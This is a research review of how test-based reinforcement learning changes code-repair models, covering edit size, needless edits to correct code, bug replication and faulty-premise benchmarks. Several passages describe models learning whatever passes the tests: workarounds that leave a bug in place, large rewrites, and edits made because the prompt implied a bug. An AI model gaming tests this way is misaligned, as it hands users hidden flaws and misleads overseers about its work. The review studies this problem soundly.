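Security flaws are harder still to catch, because they concern things a program should never do. For example, a login function might build a database query by pasting the username into the query's text. This works for ordinary names, but an attacker who enters a piece of query code as a username may be able to read other people's data. Both this function and a safe one will pass tests that check whether the right password works and the wrong one fails. A reward based on security tests would favor the safe version, but functional tests seldom include security checks. A model trained on functional tests alone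 has no direct incentive to remove an insecure pattern from the code around it, or to avoid copying it.

Unit tests miss maintainability flaws for a different reason. They run the program but don't measure how hard it is to read, so they can't reward the repair of `sum_to` more than the workaround, or penalize misleading names and duplicated code.

Tasks based on whole projects also give a model little reason to repair bugs that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails before the issue is fixed and should pass afterwards. The second passes beforehand and should still pass afterwards, which protects features that already work. If the project contains an unrelated bug that the first set doesn't depend on, repairing it can't improve the result on either set, because the second already passes with the bug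 in place. The repair could also break a test in the second set that relies on the faulty behavior, so the safest choice under this reward is to leave the bug alone.

### Could a habit of checking spread to untested bugs?

Training on one prompt changes the model's weights, which affect its answers to every prompt, so its behavior on a prompt can change even when the advantage on that prompt is zero. Test rewards could therefore teach the model behavior that the tests don't measure.

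In SWE-bench, for example, the model never sees the tests, so it can't know which flaws they will catch. Reading the code carefully and correcting whatever is wrong may be easier to learn than guessing what the tests cover. The faulty loop also looks the same whether the test is `sum_to(4) == 10` or `sum_to(0) == 0`. If training on the first test makes the model better at spotting such loops, it will probably spot them under the second test too. When tests usually catch a kind of bug, the model therefore seems very likely to learn to repair at least some of the cases they miss.

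This training is much less certain to carry over to the kinds of bugs that tests rarely catch. Finding an off-by-one error means following a loop through its steps, while finding the vulnerable login function means imagining what an attacker might type. Rewarding the first gives the model no particular reason to do the second. The model would have to learn something more general, such as checking the code for flaws before building on it.

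Some evidence suggests that models also learn a broader habit of looking for bugs. Zhan and colleagues trained models on single-line bugs in short programs, with test results as the only reward. After training, their 9-billion-parameter model used "wait", a common sign of backtracking, at least twice as often in its reasoning. On programs that were already correct, it proposed 10.8 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, up from 4.7. It also solved slightly more SWE-bench Verified issues (28.1%, up from 25.9%), although the training included no whole projects.

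Other results suggest that the learning is narrower. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained a model to repair Python with GRPO and then tested it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Its success rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Verilog differs a lot from Python, so this is a demanding test, but a general habit of careful checking should not have made the model worse. Checking also helps only if the tests are good. When Tao and colleagues gave a repair model tests written by the untrained Qwen model, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. With tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose to 65.3%.

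In all of these experiments, the prompt told the model that something needed fixing, so they can't show whether it would start looking for bugs on its own. The two accounts make different predictions about that:

| What the model receives | If it learned a general habit of checking | If it learned only what the reward required |
|---|---|---|
| A testable bug and a request to fix it | More repairs or rewrites | More repairs or rewrites |
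| A testable bug that nobody mentions | More repairs or warnings | Little change |
| A security flaw that nobody mentions | More repairs or warnings | No change |
| Correct code and a request to fix it | Returned unchanged more often | Changed at least as often as before |

Most training studies measure the top row, which can't distinguish between the accounts. On the bottom row, the results of Zhan and colleagues favor the narrower account, since test-only training made their models alter correct code more often. Testing the middle rows would require giving the same model flawed code and an unrelated request, both before and after training.

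A model that rewrites code can remove a security flaw it never detected, or copy the flaw into the new version. Fewer surviving flaws would therefore be good evidence that the model had checked for them only if it also pointed out the flaw or specifically changed the flawed lines.

### How often do training prompts contain flawed code?

Which account is right probably depends on what the model sees in training. Many reinforcement learning tasks give the model only a description of the program to write, so the only flawed code it sees is its own, and it gets no practice at questioning someone else's.

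Other tasks consist entirely of flawed code. Ke and colleagues had a model insert bugs into solutions to 2,869 Python problems, sampled 32 faulty versions of each, and kept four varied ones. They then discarded any version that still passed all the tests, which left 10,242 prompts. This made sense because a bug that passes every test gives a repair task no useful reward, but it also meant that the repair examples left out the flaws that the tests could not catch. Every prompt told the model that it was a code fixer and that the code was buggy.

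In all 5,274 of Zhan and colleagues' training tasks, too, the program has a bug that makes it fail its tests, and the prompt asks for a fix. The Qwen team's repository tasks also make clear that the code has bugs.

A model could do perfectly well on such tasks either by looking for a bug when the prompt says there is one or by always checking the code it is given. Both strategies earn the same reward, so the training data can't determine which one the model learns. The models' reasoning shows signs of the narrower strategy. In the work by Zhan and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter model trained only on test results argued about 0.6 times per 1,000 words that a bug must exist because the prompt implied it. A version whose reward also favored precise edits almost never did.

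To teach unprompted repair, a prompt would have to ask for something else, such as a new feature, in code with an unmentioned bug that makes the feature's tests fail. A model that found and repaired the bug would then earn a reward it would miss by building on the code without checking. Such tasks must occur in real projects, where new features often depend on old and faulty functions, but developers of leading models generally do not publish how many of their training tasks are of this kind.

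Quality control may remove some tests for flaws that the task description doesn't mention. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 18.8% of the 138 hard tasks had tests for behavior missing from the description. One task came from a change that fixed three problems in the same SymPy function, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The auditors reasonably counted this as a defect, because a benchmark should not penalize a model for doing what the description said. In training, though, the same task would have rewarded a model for looking beyond the reported bug, if at least one sample in the group fixed all three problems.

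## What changes when a model is trained with test rewards to fix bugs?

Several research groups have measured how well a model fixes bugs before and after training it with rewards for passing tests. These experiments come closest to showing what the training causes, because nothing else about the model changes. But their prompts all ask for a fix, so the results can't show whether a model would repair code unprompted.

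Some of the papers call the untrained version the "base" model. These models could already follow instructions, so "starting model" is a safer name.

### More fixes, but larger ones

Ke and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model from Alibaba, to fix Python programs, and trained separate copies to fix Verilog. For Python, they tested the models on HumanEvalFix, whose bugs people planted by hand. For Verilog, they had language models plant bugs in 352 correct programs.

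To count small repairs separately from large ones, the researchers devised a score called fix_p@k. An answer qualifies if it passes all the tests and changes at most p times as many lines as the reference fix. The researchers sampled n = 20 answers per bug, counted the c that qualified, and averaged the following over all bugs:

$$\mathrm{fix}_p@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers qualifies. For k = 1 it equals c/n, so fix_1@1 is the share of answers that pass while changing no more lines than the reference fix.

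The score measures the size of an edit, not whether the model corrected the right line. For example, a finished version of the faulty `sum_to` function ends with `return total`, and the reference fix changes only the loop line. Replacing the body with `return n * (n + 1) // 2` changes one line and deletes three, so it fails even the looser fix_2. But a workaround that changes the last line to `return total + n` also counts as precise, although it leaves the faulty loop in place.

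The table shows the results, in percent, of training on test results alone. The last two columns show fix_1@1 divided by pass@1, the share of successful fixes that were precise.

| Model and language | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | fix_1@1 before | fix_1@1 after | Precise share before | Precise share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78 | 80.52 | 33.72 | 34.27 | 63 | 43 |
| 7B, Python | 86.28 | 89.82 | 60.67 | 47.44 | 70 | 53 |
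| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 | 47.90 | 34.08 | 18.55 | 74 | 39 |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 | 68.37 | 36.70 | 8.49 | 64 | 12 |

The models fixed more bugs in all four cases, but a smaller share of their fixes were precise. The 3B model made precise Python repairs about as often as before, with fix_1@1 staying at about 34%. Its pass@1 rose by almost 27 points, so nearly all of the net gain came from larger edits.

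Training also reduced the benefit of extra attempts. Before training, the 7B model made a precise Python repair in 60.67% of single attempts, and ten attempts produced at least one such repair for 74.24% of bugs. After training, these figures were 47.44% and 49.09%, so for any given bug the model made a precise repair either almost every time or almost never. The 3B model's ten-attempt score fell from 60.93% to 41.66%, even though its single-attempt score held steady.

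Precise repairs probably became rarer because attempts at them failed more often. If training only strengthened whichever kind of success was already more common, small repairs should have become more common, because they made up most of the successes at the start. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug. It tries a small edit five times and succeeds three times, and it rewrites the program three times and succeeds every time. As in the earlier example, six of eight attempts pass, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The advantages add up to −1.73 for the small edits and +1.73 for the rewrites. Training then moves the model towards rewriting, although half of its successes were small edits and it tried small edits more often.

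In these experiments, a model can realistically rewrite the code instead of repairing it because the prompt describes the problem. A model that can solve the problem from scratch doesn't need to find the bug. Ke and colleagues similarly explain that the trained model makes large changes to find a correct solution. But they did not compare how often attempts with small and large changes fail, so this explanation is a guess.

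A rewrite can also reproduce the original mistake. One HumanEvalFix function should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The planted bug swapped two rounding functions, which gave 14 and −14. The model trained only on test results replaced the existing logic with its own, which rounds 14.5 correctly but still turns −14.5 into −14. A model trained with an additional penalty for large edits only swapped the two functions back.

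After training on Python, the 7B model also made larger edits in Verilog, a language it had not trained on. It fixed fewer Verilog bugs, as described earlier, and made far fewer precise repairs (10.88%, down from 36.38%). The tendency to make large edits seems to have transferred better than the ability to fix bugs.

### Three model sizes, and programs with nothing wrong

Zhan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on newer models that reason before they answer. They tested the models on 1,205 held-out programs with single-line bugs and on the 1,512 correct programs mentioned earlier. Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs. The no-op rate is the share of correct programs that the model returned unchanged, and the damage rate is the share that failed their tests after the model's attempted fix. All figures except edited lines are percentages.

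| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Mean edited lines | No-op rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| After test rewards | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B before | 41.2 | 43.9 | 13.7 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| After test rewards | 63.9 | 41.7 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B before | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| After test rewards | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |

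Pass rates rose at every model size. Edit precision fell, but by much less than precise repairs fell in most of Ke and colleagues' experiments. The evidence that this training makes models edit more is also mixed. During training, the 4B model's average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. On the held-out programs, however, the trained 4B and 9B models edited fewer lines than the starting models, and the 27B model edited only slightly more. The average can fall if a model makes fewer very large failed edits, even while its successful fixes get longer. Among the starting models' answers, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass (a correlation of 0.13 at 4B and 0.14 at 9B), so rewriting may have had no advantage here.

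The results on correct programs were also mixed. The trained models altered more of them than the starting models did, but broke fewer. Assuming that programs returned unchanged still pass, the starting models broke 22–29% of the correct programs they altered, while the trained models broke 16–22%. Training therefore made unnecessary edits safer, at least for functions the tests covered.

Some of the drop in the no-op rate could be chance. Zhan and colleagues report variation between repeated runs only for their own method, whose no-op rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 points at 4B and 2.7 at 9B. Training on test results alone lowered the rate by 11.3, 5.9 and 4.2 points. One of the smaller drops alone would be weak evidence, but the rate fell at all three model sizes.

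The first prompt told the models to fix the bugs even when there were none, so the researchers tried a second prompt that asked them to check for bugs first and return sound code unchanged. This raised the no-op rate of the 9B starting model from 36.6% to 71.0%, so much of the needless editing came from following the first prompt literally. But the 9B model trained on test results reached only 51.5% with the second prompt. At all three sizes, the gap between the starting model and the trained one was wider under the second prompt than under the first. The training seems to have made the models less willing to leave code alone, even when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

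Results on larger pieces of software were also mixed. On 484 tasks with bugs that spanned several lines or sat in whole projects, training on test results changed edit precision by −2.7 points at 4B, +0.1 at 9B and −9.0 at 27B. On SWE-bench Verified, the 27B model solved slightly more issues after training (69.5%, up from 67.9%), and its successful patches changed 47% more lines than the official ones, down from 62%. When the researchers applied the official fix in advance, leaving nothing to repair, the starting model broke 11.0% of the projects and the trained one broke 13.1%. On short programs, training had instead reduced the damage, perhaps because a needless edit can cause trouble in fewer places there than in a project.

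### Finding the bug and editing only the bug

A model that makes a large edit may still have found the faulty line and then also changed others. The reasoning that Zhan and colleagues' models wrote before answering offers some evidence on this.

Before training, the 9B model quoted every buggy line word for word in 43% of its reasoning traces. After training on test results alone, it did so in 78%. The trained model also wrote longer traces, with about two and a half times as many quoted snippets on average, so it would have quoted the buggy lines more often by chance, even without getting better at locating bugs.

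A second experiment makes it more likely that training improved localization. The researchers gave the 9B model's reasoning to the untrained 27B model, which continued from it and wrote the fix. With reasoning from the 9B model before training, the 27B model's edit precision rose from 51.0% to 53.6%, but its pass rate fell from 73.8% to 66.4%. With reasoning from the 9B model after training on test results, its precision rose to 58.4% and its pass rate stayed about the same. The trained model's reasoning evidently helped another model make more targeted edits, even though the 9B model's own edits had not become more precise.

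The 4B model shows much less of this. It quoted every buggy line in 40% of its traces after training, up from 36%, although its pass rate rose by almost 19 points. Its score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short functions do, fell from 85.9% to 64.6%, while the 9B model's score rose a little. The 4B model apparently learned to fix more programs without getting better at reading code.

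Training on test results probably improved the 9B model's ability to find bugs, but it did not make the model limit its edits to those bugs, which the reward did not encourage.

### Adding a reward for small edits

If the problem is the reward, adding a term for small edits should change the outcome without any new training examples. Ke and colleagues tested this with EA-GRPO, in which a passing answer loses a little of its reward if it edits more lines than the other passing answers to the same prompt. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the answers pass, so that the model learns to fix bugs before it learns to keep its edits small. The method measures edits by comparing the answer with the buggy program, so it needs no reference fix.

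The penalty is at most 5% of the reward, but it raised the 7B model's precise repairs to 81.62% on Python and 68.11% on Verilog, compared with 47.44% and 8.49% after training on test results alone. Pass@1 was also slightly higher in both languages. Such a small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. When all the answers pass, their rewards differ only because of edit size, and dividing by the small spread makes these differences count as much as if the rewards had varied widely.

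Short edits aren't always good edits, though, so Zhan and colleagues designed a reward that checks what each change accomplishes. They call the method PreciseCoder. It works as follows:

1. Compare the model's program with the buggy one and match each block of changed lines to a bug in the reference fix.
2. For each bug, take the reference fix, replace its correction of that bug with the model's change, and run the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that bug, even if it got another one wrong.
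3. Calculate recall, the share of bugs for which the model gets credit, and precision, the share of its edited lines that were needed. To find the needed lines, look for the smallest part of the change that still fixes the bug.
4. Combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F₁. If the whole program passes, recall counts as 1.

The test result then makes up two thirds of the reward and F₁ the remaining third. Suppose a model corrects the loop in `sum_to` but also renames `total` to `result` in the three other lines. The program passes, but only one of the four edited lines needed to change, so precision is 0.25 and F₁ is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for changing the loop alone. The optimizer normalizes each part within the group before adding them. The researchers chose the weights so that a passing answer always ranks above a failing one.

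This reward also gives a training signal on some prompts where a simple pass-or-fail reward gives none. In one PreciseCoder training run with a 4B model, all six answers passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%, so a reward based only on tests would have given no signal in 65% of groups. With PreciseCoder's reward, that share fell to 39%, and in most of those groups all six answers were the same correct fix.

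The next table compares the methods on the 9B model. The last row is from a separate experiment in which the researchers kept the test reward for buggy programs but added 1,055 correct programs to the training set. They still told the model in the prompt that these programs had bugs, and the model scored well on them only by returning them unchanged.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Pass rate | Edit precision | Mean edited lines | No-op rate | Damage rate |
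|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 43.9 | 13.7 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| Test rewards only | 63.9 | 41.7 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 |
| EA-GRPO | 59.3 | 67.0 | 3.5 | 47.0 | 13.5 |
| PreciseCoder | 62.5 | 67.7 | 3.0 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| Test rewards plus correct programs | 61.3 | 55.1 | 5.9 | 71.8 | 7.9 |

PreciseCoder had similar effects at the other model sizes. Edit precision reached 64.9% and the no-op rate 48.0% at 4B, compared with 79.2% and 45.8% at 27B. Pass rates were about the same as with test rewards alone at 4B (55.3%) and three points higher at 27B (79.3%). EA-GRPO had a lower pass rate than test rewards alone at 4B and 9B, but a slightly higher one at 27B. Checking each edit may therefore have less of an advantage over penalizing its size in stronger models.

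PreciseCoder never trained on a correct program, so its higher no-op rate must have carried over from learning to make smaller edits. In the last row, learning to leave correct programs alone also made the model's edits to buggy programs more precise. That experiment also bears on how models learn to assume that a bug exists, because adding correct programs as only about a sixth of the expanded training set made the 9B model leave correct code alone more than twice as often as after training with test rewards alone.

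Zhan and colleagues conclude that when PreciseCoder leaves correct code unchanged, it has tested possible bugs and rejected them. On correct programs, the 9B version raised 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 after training on test results alone. It left the program unchanged more often when it raised more possible bugs, from 21% in the quarter of cases with the fewest to 68% in the quarter with the most.

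The model may have left some correct programs unchanged because it ran out of tokens before settling on an edit, rather than because it had concluded that the code was correct. It reached its limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens on 99% of the correct programs, and it repeated its most common sentence an average of 195 times. When it reached the limit, it returned the program unchanged 52% of the time. When it stopped earlier, usually because it had identified an apparent bug, it returned the program unchanged only 14% of the time. A model that learned to stop and report that a program was correct would be more convincing evidence of checking.

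Other teams found much the same effect. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programs with mechanically planted bugs and tested it on kinds of bugs it had not seen in training. With a reward for correctness alone, the model passed 73.5% of the tasks, and its successful edits exceeded the minimal fix by an average of 18.9% of the program's tokens. When the researchers also penalized excess edits, it passed 78.2% with an average excess of 5.0%. They didn't test the starting model in exactly the same setup, but in a version with one bug per program, the starting model passed 74.5% with an average excess of 8.9%. This suggests that the reward for correctness alone made the edits larger without fixing more bugs.

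Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate minimal fixes, without reinforcement learning. It then fixed 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but only 45.8% of bugs of new kinds, so it had mostly learned to undo particular types of damage. In another test, they froze the original weights and trained only a relatively small set of added ones. With the largest set, the model's edits were almost exactly the same size as after full training, so the researchers regard minimal editing as a preference that a model can pick up rather than a new coding skill.

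Rewarding small edits can lead a model to omit necessary changes. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) multiplied a test-based reward by a reward for similarity to the original code, which roughly halved the edits of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the trained model sometimes left out small changes that the task required, such as carrying a renamed identifier through a function. The tasks were requested changes rather than bug fixes.

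Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the reward determines how a model repairs code. Test rewards raise the number of successful fixes and may help a model find the fault, but they don't by themselves teach it to change only the faulty lines. The same models, trained on the same buggy programs, do learn this when they are also rewarded for precise edits.

### Would bugs written by people give the same results?

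Most of these results come from bugs that researchers or models planted. A planted bug usually sits in otherwise correct code and has a known one-line fix, which makes edit size easy to measure, but real mistakes are often messier.

The tendency to rewrite also appears with real mistakes. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used 22,000 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests and the fixes people later wrote. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on unit-test results and told it not to rewrite everything from scratch. It fixed more bugs but learned to rewrite the programs anyway, making far larger edits than people had.

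The researchers then trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human fixes from the first model's. They multiplied the test result by the discriminator's estimate that a person had written the fix, so a fix had to pass the tests and look human to earn a high reward. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with test results alone, and the edits stayed close to human size. When they rewarded the model only for fixes that looked human, its edits were small but it didn't fix more bugs.

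It is less certain that skill at fixing planted bugs carries over to bugs that people write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to plant bugs and fix them. It earned rewards for planting bugs that it could fix only some of the time and for producing fixes that passed the tests. The planted bugs got harder and the model got better at fixing them. But its success rate on bugs from other sources rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. The tests could confirm that a planted bug broke the program, but not that it resembled a mistake a person would make.

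Adding 900 more realistic bugs reduced the problem. The researchers mixed them into the repair training and also rewarded the model for planting similar bugs. This raised the average success rate by 7 points over ordinary self-play, with a gain of 3.4 points on human-written bugs. Annotators introduced these human-written bugs deliberately, so they may differ from programmers' accidental mistakes.

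Zhu and colleagues found that training with the reward for small edits made their models' edits to real buggy code smaller but did not help them fix more bugs. They trained the models on a different language, then tested them on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. After training, the 4B model changed an average of 35.3 tokens instead of 51.9, and it fixed 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before. The 14B model also made smaller edits and fixed about as many bugs as before.

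These experiments also measure only an extra round of training, not all the training that follows the base model. Zhu et al., Damani et al. and Choi et al. all started from instruction-tuned models. The 4B and 9B models that Zhan et al. used wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per answer before the experiment began, so they had clearly been trained on more than text prediction. Ke et al. don't specify which version of Qwen2.5-Coder they used, but their 7B model fixed 86% of the HumanEvalFix bugs before the extra training, which suggests it wasn't a base model, since most base models do poorly on that benchmark. Some of the newer starting models may already have been trained on test rewards, since the Qwen team uses them routinely. If so, the experiments understate how much such rewards change a model's success rate and the size of its edits over its whole training.

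## Do reasoning models still continue bugs in code-completion tests?

In code-completion tests, a model writes the next lines of a program without any mention of a bug, so these tests come closer than repair tests to showing what it does unprompted. Researchers have rarely run them on reasoning models. In the clearest result, from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 completed lines that programmers had once got wrong and wrote the old bug almost as often as the fix. This is weaker evidence about repair than it seems, because nobody had planted a flaw in the code that R1 received.

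### Completing lines that programmers once got wrong

That result comes from *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, which takes its tasks from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. The researchers left out bugs that developers had fixed by adding or deleting code, so they could compare each completion with both the buggy line and its fix. That left 546 tasks. If the bug was on line 50, the model received the first 49 lines and wrote what came next. The prompt asked for only the continuation, without comments or repeated code, and only the first line of the answer counted.

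A completed line usually can't run on its own, so the researchers compared text instead of running tests. They scored the similarity between the model's line *s* and a known line *t* as follows:

$$\text{similarity}(s,t)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,t)}{L}+1-\frac{\mathrm{edits}(s,t)}{L}\right)$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both lines in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Edits" is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one line into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer line. Each completion was identical to the fix, identical to the bug, closer to one of them, or unlike both (below 0.4). For comparison, the models also completed 546 ordinary lines with similar structure, mostly from the same files.

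The table shows the number of completions in each group, out of 546. DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model.

| Model | Identical to fix | Identical to bug | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Ordinary lines: exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 183 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 248 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 163 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 142 |
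| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 101 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 85 |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 65 | 116 | 113 | 163 |

The seven models in the main comparison wrote an average of 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. This even split applies only to places where a programmer had made a mistake, as with the Java bugs that Jesse and colleagues used. When the researchers had models pick the best of several candidate lines, about half of the picks that resembled either version were still closer to the bug.

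### What the DeepSeek-R1 run shows

The researchers left reasoning models out of the main comparison because they are too slow for autocomplete, but ran R1 separately. It wrote the exact fix 76 times and the exact bug 65 times. If the two had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 40% of the time, so the run provides little evidence that R1 favored the fix.

On ordinary lines, R1 exactly matched the programmer's code 163 times. At the bug-prone locations, it exactly matched either the buggy or the fixed version 141 times. It seems to have predicted programmers' code almost as well at those locations, but the code it predicted was often the buggy version.

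R1's results were also very close to those of GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, but the two models differ in far more than their reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, would have been a better comparison, but it was not tested.

The run has a more basic limitation as a test of repair, because it used bug-prone locations rather than planted bugs. For `sum_to`, this method would show the model the code up to `total = 0` and check whether it wrote `range(1, n)` or `range(1, n + 1)` in the next line. A planted-bug test would show it the short loop, with `range(1, n)` already written, and check what it wrote next. R1 might tend to write the short loop itself and still be good at correcting one it was given.

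Text similarity can also misjudge a line. In `sum_to`, `for i in range(n+1):` is correct, because starting from 0 doesn't change the total. If the formula is applied to every character, this line scores 0.83 against the bug and 0.80 against the fix, so it counts as closer to the bug. With spaces around the plus sign, it scores 0.82 against the bug and 0.88 against the fix, so it counts as closer to the fix. Ten volunteers agreed with the study's categories for 251 of 300 completions, but they too judged the code without running it. The exact matches are therefore better evidence than the near ones. Even an exact copy of the bug might have been harmless if the model had compensated for it further down, in code the study didn't score.

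### Did the models remember the bugs?

The Defects4J bugs are old and public, so a model may have seen both the buggy and fixed versions of a line in training. The researchers took exact matches as a sign of memorization. An exact match can also mean that the line was the obvious one to write, so they repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of faulty contest programs from late 2021 to 2023.

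GPT-4o reproduced the bug exactly in 27.8% of completions on Defects4J and 6.2% on ConDefects, while its rate of reproducing the fix exactly fell from 27.7% to 11.2%. These drops are consistent with GPT-4o having memorized much of Defects4J, although contest programs also differ from large Java projects in other ways. When near matches are included, GPT-4o was still about as likely to write something like the bug (29.9%) as something like the fix (28.5%). The researchers ran only GPT-4o and Gemma on ConDefects, so it is unclear how much memorization contributed to R1's result.

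Memorization is probably not the whole explanation, at least for base models. *Model See, Model Do?* checked Jesse and colleagues' pairs of Java bugs and fixes against the Stack v2, a public code collection that supplied most of the code the tested models were trained on. Neither the bug nor the fix appeared there for 67% of the pairs, and the models still wrote the bug more often than the fix for those pairs.

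The same study found some signal in the models' probabilities that favored the fix. In 76–79% of the unseen pairs, the least likely token in the fixed line was more probable than the least likely token in the buggy line, but other measures favored the fix only slightly. The study didn't include any reasoning models, which might make better use of this signal because they can reason about a line before writing it.

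### Requests with something wrong in them

A second 2025 study included more reasoning models and asked whether they would point out that something in a request was wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, built a benchmark called FPBench, short for Faulty Premises Bench. It takes programming problems from HumanEval and a similar collection and damages them in one of three ways, with 600 problems for each:

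- **Rule-based deletion** removes the second most important piece of information, as measured by a formula. The researchers chose the second because removing the most important one could make the whole problem meaningless.
- **Random deletion** removes a variable name, a constant, an operator or a descriptive comment.
- **Misleading text** adds a false comment or hint, such as a comment that a loop doesn't affect any variables when it does.

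The researchers counted how often each model reported the problem, first without any hint and then with an instruction to check the request for errors before answering. The table shows results for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Reported without a reminder | Reported with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 57% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 30% | 72% |
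| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 26% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | No | 26% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 23% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 23% | 56% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 16% | 68% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 12% | 71% |

Without a reminder, the reasoning model R1 reported the most problems of all 15 models, and another reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reported the fewest. With a reminder, o4-mini reported 71%, so its low score without one was clearly not because it couldn't find the errors. Reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will report problems in its input without a reminder.

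Comparing the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, comes closest to comparing the same model without and with reasoning training. R1 scored 14 points higher than V3 both with and without the reminder, and the reminder added 20 points for each. R1 may therefore have been better at finding problems but just as dependent on the reminder. But V3 had its own later training, so it isn't simply R1 before reinforcement learning.

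FPBench measures only whether a model points out a flaw, so a model that silently guessed the missing constant and wrote a correct program would get no credit. Answer length may also affect the results. R1's answers to undamaged problems averaged 1,756 tokens, compared with 545 for o4-mini, which gave R1 more room to mention a doubt.

Some prompts also discouraged the behavior that the benchmark was meant to measure. In part of the misleading-text group, the model had to predict the output of working code with false comments. One prompt template told the model to ignore the comments and not to write any extra information, so a model that followed those instructions could not report that the comments were false. These tasks also differ from planted-bug tests because the flaw was in the comments rather than the code.

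*CodeCrash* (2025) offers somewhat better evidence that reasoning helps models resist misleading text. It changed the structure of code or added false text to it, then tested how well 17 models understood the code and predicted its behavior. The three reasoning models withstood every type of change better than the others, although plausible false hints sometimes caused them to reason excessively and fail. The models didn't have to write or repair any code.

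### No results on corrupted code prefixes

There appear to be no published results for reasoning models on buggy-HumanEval, buggy-FixEval or a similar set of buggy, unfinished programs. Dinh and colleagues tested only CodeGen and InCoder, and CodeGen-2B's 3.1% on buggy-HumanEval can't be used to predict how a current model would perform. R1 and o4-mini are now old, so even their results on the other tests may not apply to newer models.

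*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) did give newer models faulty programs, but it told them where to look. It used 538 Python programs with real bugs, and each model received a program with either a correct diagnosis or one that confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. For example, one program crashed because it called a method by a misspelled name, but the false diagnosis blamed the right-turn logic in a different method.

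| Model | Passed with correct diagnosis | Passed with false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The models usually recognized that the false diagnosis was wrong when the researchers asked about it separately, but they fixed fewer programs when they received it as an instruction. They were free to correct the real bug as well, and GPT-5.3 Codex usually produced a working program.

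The study provides little evidence on whether reasoning would have helped. In the main runs, which had a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer, GPT-5.3 Codex used a low level of reasoning and the other models used none. The researchers also tried higher levels on a sample of 100 programs, but most models used up their token allowance before writing any code, so their failures don't show that they reasoned about the bug and still got it wrong.

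### When the format rules out a repair

A future test of reasoning models on flawed prefixes would also need to let the models change the code they are given. A model that may only add code after the cursor can't repair an earlier line even if it has found the bug, which is why Dinh and colleagues let the finished program differ from the flawed prefix.

The options for `sum_to` depend on what the model is allowed to return:

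| Allowed output | Repair the loop | Work around it | Rewrite the function | Warn the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lines at the cursor | No | Yes | Only by defining it again below | Only in a code comment |
| An edit near the cursor | If the loop is close enough | Yes | Only if it is short | Only in a code comment |
| The whole function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a code comment |
| An ordinary chat reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

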